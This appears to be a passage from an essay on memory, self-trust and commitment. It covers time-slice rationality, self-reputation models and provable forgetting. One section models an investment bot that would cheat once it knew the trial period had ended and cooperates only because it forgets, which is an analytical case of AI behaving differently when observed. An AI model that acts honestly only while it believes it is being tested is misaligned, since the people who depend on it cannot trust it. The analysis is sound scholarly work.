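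A second example doesn't depend on that principle. A machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveller, but each copy can work out what to believe about a subject like physics from her evidence without settling that dispute.

The same test works on the caretaker. If an exact copy replaced her overnight, the copy would have just as much reason to trust the notebook, because she would share the writer's goals and habits. If the original caretaker woke with quite different goals, she would have less reason to follow the notebook's instructions, despite being the same person. As with unremembered instructions, being the same person matters mainly because it suggests that the two selves have similar goals and habits.

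Hedden's rule for deferring to others makes no distinction between selves and strangers either. An expert, in this sense, is anyone you believe to have all your evidence and more, and to judge it rationally. If Cr is your credence, the rule is

Cr(A | an expert has credence n in A) = n.

On Tuesday, the caretaker therefore has the same reason to defer to the neighbour about Monday's weather forecast as to her Monday self, if he also heard it and she can rely on his judgement.

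Hedden also uses the comparison with other people to answer the argument that a sure loss proves irrationality. A Dutch strategy, in Hedden's view, is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Bradley's bets on cloud fit this pattern. Monday's caretaker is 90% confident of cloud and bets on it, while Tuesday's has forgotten the forecast, is only 50% confident, and bets against it. Suppose the bookmaker adds 10p to the second bet to make it attractive. Both selves want the caretaker to have as much money as possible, so each counts the results of both bets. In each cell below, the first figure is the expected total in pounds by Monday's credences and the second is the total by Tuesday's:

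| | Tuesday's self refuses | Tuesday's self bets |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's self refuses | 0 and 0 | −3.90 and 0.10 |
| Monday's self bets | 0.90 and −3.50 | −3.00 and −3.40 |

Each self expects to do better by betting, whatever the other does, but both would rather neither bet than both bet. Hedden argues that the selves already share an interest and disagree only about how to promote it, so they face this dilemma even though, unlike the prisoners in the standard version, they care about each other. Team reasoning wouldn't solve the problem, because each would conclude that the best plan for the whole person was to make its own bet and have the other refuse. Bradley's remedy, deferring to the better-informed self, still works if Tuesday's caretaker learns of Monday's bet.

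The thesis is less convincing for people with ordinary memories, if Barnett is right that memory preserves the grounds of a belief as well as the belief. The caretaker has no such memory of Monday, so this objection doesn't apply to her. Her power to bind her later selves is a harder test for the thesis. If a stranger locked her storeroom without asking, she could object that he had no right to, but Monday's caretaker was locking her own door. So identity may affect who has the right to impose a constraint, even if it doesn't affect what anyone should believe about the danger behind the door. Hedden's paper deals only with belief, so it doesn't address that right.

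### Why a stranger's agreement may be worth more

An agent's similarity to an earlier self makes that self easier to trust but less useful as a check. A second report adds less if it has the same source as the first, as when a neighbour copies a gauge reading, and Hedden notes that this is true whether the reports come from one person or two. If two selves have the same blind spots, their reports aren't independent, even if neither has read the other's notes.

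Suppose the caretaker has to decide which of two pipes feeds the boiler, and her judgement on such questions is right 80% of the time. On Tuesday she reaches a conclusion, then finds that Monday's self reached the same one. If their errors were independent, she could be 94% confident. But suppose the two selves are bound to give the same answer, right or wrong, on half of all questions because they reason in the same way. Both are then right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so their agreement justifies a confidence of only 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12), or 86%. If they are bound to agree on nine questions in ten, the figure falls to 81%, hardly more than the 80% her own judgement justifies alone.

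If a neighbour's errors were independent of the caretaker's, he would need to be right only 60% of the time for his agreement to justify the same 86% confidence. In the case of nine questions in ten, about 52% would be enough. She may therefore learn more from a mediocre plumber than from a better judge who thinks as she does.

If Monday's self usually reasons as the caretaker does but reached a different conclusion, a likely explanation is that Monday's self had different evidence. The caretaker should look for that evidence before she overrules the note. A stranger, by contrast, may disagree just because he thinks differently.

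### Can an agent have a reputation with itself?

A merchant who cheats one customer may lose others who hear about it. In their work on personal rules, Bénabou and Tirole argue that people can also have a reputation with themselves. A personal rule is a promise to oneself, such as never to eat dessert, that nobody else enforces. Breaking it can convince the person that she is weak-willed and that there is no point in trying again. Fear of this gives her a reason to keep the rule.

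The explanation depends on forgetting. In the model, a person discovers how strong her will is only while she is resisting a temptation, and afterwards she can't recall the feeling, so she has to infer her strength of will from what she did. If she remembered her motives perfectly, she would learn nothing new about herself from her actions.

Suppose that on both Monday and Tuesday the caretaker can either rest, which is worth 4, or start clearing a drain. Finishing the drain is worth 7, a benefit of 17 minus 10 for the effort, and giving up halfway is worth 5. In the morning, rest is so tempting that she values it at 6, so she starts only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she is strong-willed and will finish.

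By the afternoon, finishing would add 12 to the benefit. A strong-willed caretaker feels the effort as 10 and carries on. A weak-willed one feels it as 12.5, so she would give up if only that day mattered. But suppose she began Monday 60% confident that she was strong-willed. If Tuesday's self finds out that she gave up, she will conclude that she is weak-willed and rest, which is worth 4, when even a half-cleared drain would have been worth 5. If λ is the probability that she finds out, giving up on Monday loses an expected λ on Tuesday. Finishing loses only 0.5 on Monday, so a weak-willed caretaker finishes if λ is above 1/2.

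In the model, λ is the chance that a person later becomes aware of her lapse. A full erasure removes her memory of both the act and the motive, so λ becomes the chance that a record or physical trace reveals the lapse. If λ is zero, a weak-willed caretaker always gives up. She may keep clearing a drain outside the kitchen window because she would later see it half-cleared, but the risk of discovery probably won't stop her from smoking in the garden, since a cigarette leaves little trace.

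Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that supports part of this account. The experimenters first found amounts for which each participant would take a smaller sum immediately over a larger one six days later. When they told participants that the same choice would come up four more times, 33% switched to the larger sum, although they remained free to choose differently each time. This suggests that people treat a choice as a precedent. However, the participants could remember their choices, and the experiment did not test whether they worried about their willpower in particular.

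A journal can replace the missing memory only if the person has a reason to keep it honestly. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone who finished the job writes it down, someone who gave up leaves the page blank, and the next self treats a blank page as a sign of failure. This works if making up a believable success is more trouble than it is worth, so a journal that only requires ticking a box is useless. In the drain example, a weak-willed caretaker could gain at most 1 from a false entry, so she will stay honest if faking one takes a modest amount of effort.

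The journal should also record the circumstances of a lapse. If she records only that she gave up, a later self can't tell whether she was weak-willed or had a fever. Bénabou and Tirole show that a strong-willed person may then keep working despite a fever to avoid looking weak to herself. They use this to explain some compulsive behaviour, and find that such a person could be better off forgetting her lapses.

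A lock guarantees one day's work, but it can prevent a reputation from forming. Suppose the caretaker starts only 40% confident that she is strong-willed, and Tuesday's self is sure to see what Monday's did. If a lock forces her to finish on Monday, the cleared drain is no evidence that she is strong-willed, so on Tuesday, without a lock, she rests. If there is no lock on Monday, a weak-willed caretaker still finishes two times in three in the model's equilibrium. A cleared drain then raises Tuesday's confidence to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), or 50%, and she starts the next drain half the time.

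### When outsiders prefer an agent that forgets

Bobble, the investment bot, is trustworthy because it forgets and so cannot tell a free trial from the real exchange. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with payoffs for a case where Alice has 0.1 to invest. If she walks away, she keeps it and Bobble gets nothing. If Bobble cheats during the trial, it gets nothing and Alice ends up with 0.2, including compensation. If it cheats after the trial, it gets 3 and she gets nothing. If it cooperates throughout, it gets 2 and she gets 1.

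With perfect recall, Bobble would cheat after the trial, because 3 is more than 2, so Alice walks away. Without recall, Bobble must cooperate with the same probability p at both stages, and if Alice invests, it expects

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p².

This rises all the way to p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. Alice expects p² + 0.2(1 − p), which is at least 0.19 for any p, so she should invest even if she is unsure how Bobble will behave.

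Bobble would do better to cheat some of the time if cheating after the trial brought it more than 4, twice what it gets by cooperating. At 6, for example, its best plan would be to cheat with probability 1/4 at each stage. Cooperation also depends on Bobble having no other way to tell the stages apart, such as a log or a look at Alice's account, and on Alice being sure of this.

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) consider how an agent could prove that it has forgotten something. They imagine a pill that erases chosen information. The person who takes it knows afterward that she took it, and other people can watch her do so. Software can come close to this by running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can prove to outsiders which program is running, so they can check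 that the program deletes what it learns. The proof isn't perfect, because researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring things like the timing of memory access.

Provable forgetting could solve a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to buy it. In Schlegel and Sun's example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB pays first, through an intermediary, and then checks the list. It can then either keep the list or take an amnesia pill and get its money back. It gains nothing by pretending to be dissatisfied, because it would forget the names. The KGB can also require the seller to take the pill, so that he can't sell the list to anyone else.

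Forgetting can also reassure a customer that a seller won't use his purchases against him. Suppose a pharmacist sells the same customer one dose a day for two days, and the most he would pay for a dose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she remembers whether he bought on the first day, he has a reason to hold back, because buying reveals that he would pay more. In equilibrium she charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who value the dose at 0.6 or more buy it. On the second day she charges those customers 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. Her average revenue over the two days is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the customer knows that she will forget him, she can charge 0.5 each day and sell half the time, which raises the two-day average to 0.5.

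Threats also lose their force. Schlegel and Sun describe a criminal gang that kills business owners who offer it too little money, so that later victims will be afraid to do the same. If only one owner forgets the killings, he gains nothing, because the gang would still kill him to frighten the others. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees them do it, the gang can no longer profit from its reputation. This protection lasts only while the owners keep forgetting, since they would learn from any killing they remembered. The caretaker's memory is erased every night, so a bully would have to rebuild his reputation each morning. But she would also forget catching the coal merchant cheating, which protects him.

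The notebook can undo all these advantages. An information seller has no reason to rely on the caretaker to forget his secret if she can copy it into the notebook before she goes to bed, and a bully can build a reputation if she writes down his threats. She could offer outsiders a more limited assurance by letting the neighbour watch what she records. After inspecting a secret recipe for boiler cleaner, for instance, she could write "looked at the recipe, decided not to buy" and leave out the ingredients. Her successor would know not to ask for another look, and the inventor could still sell the recipe.
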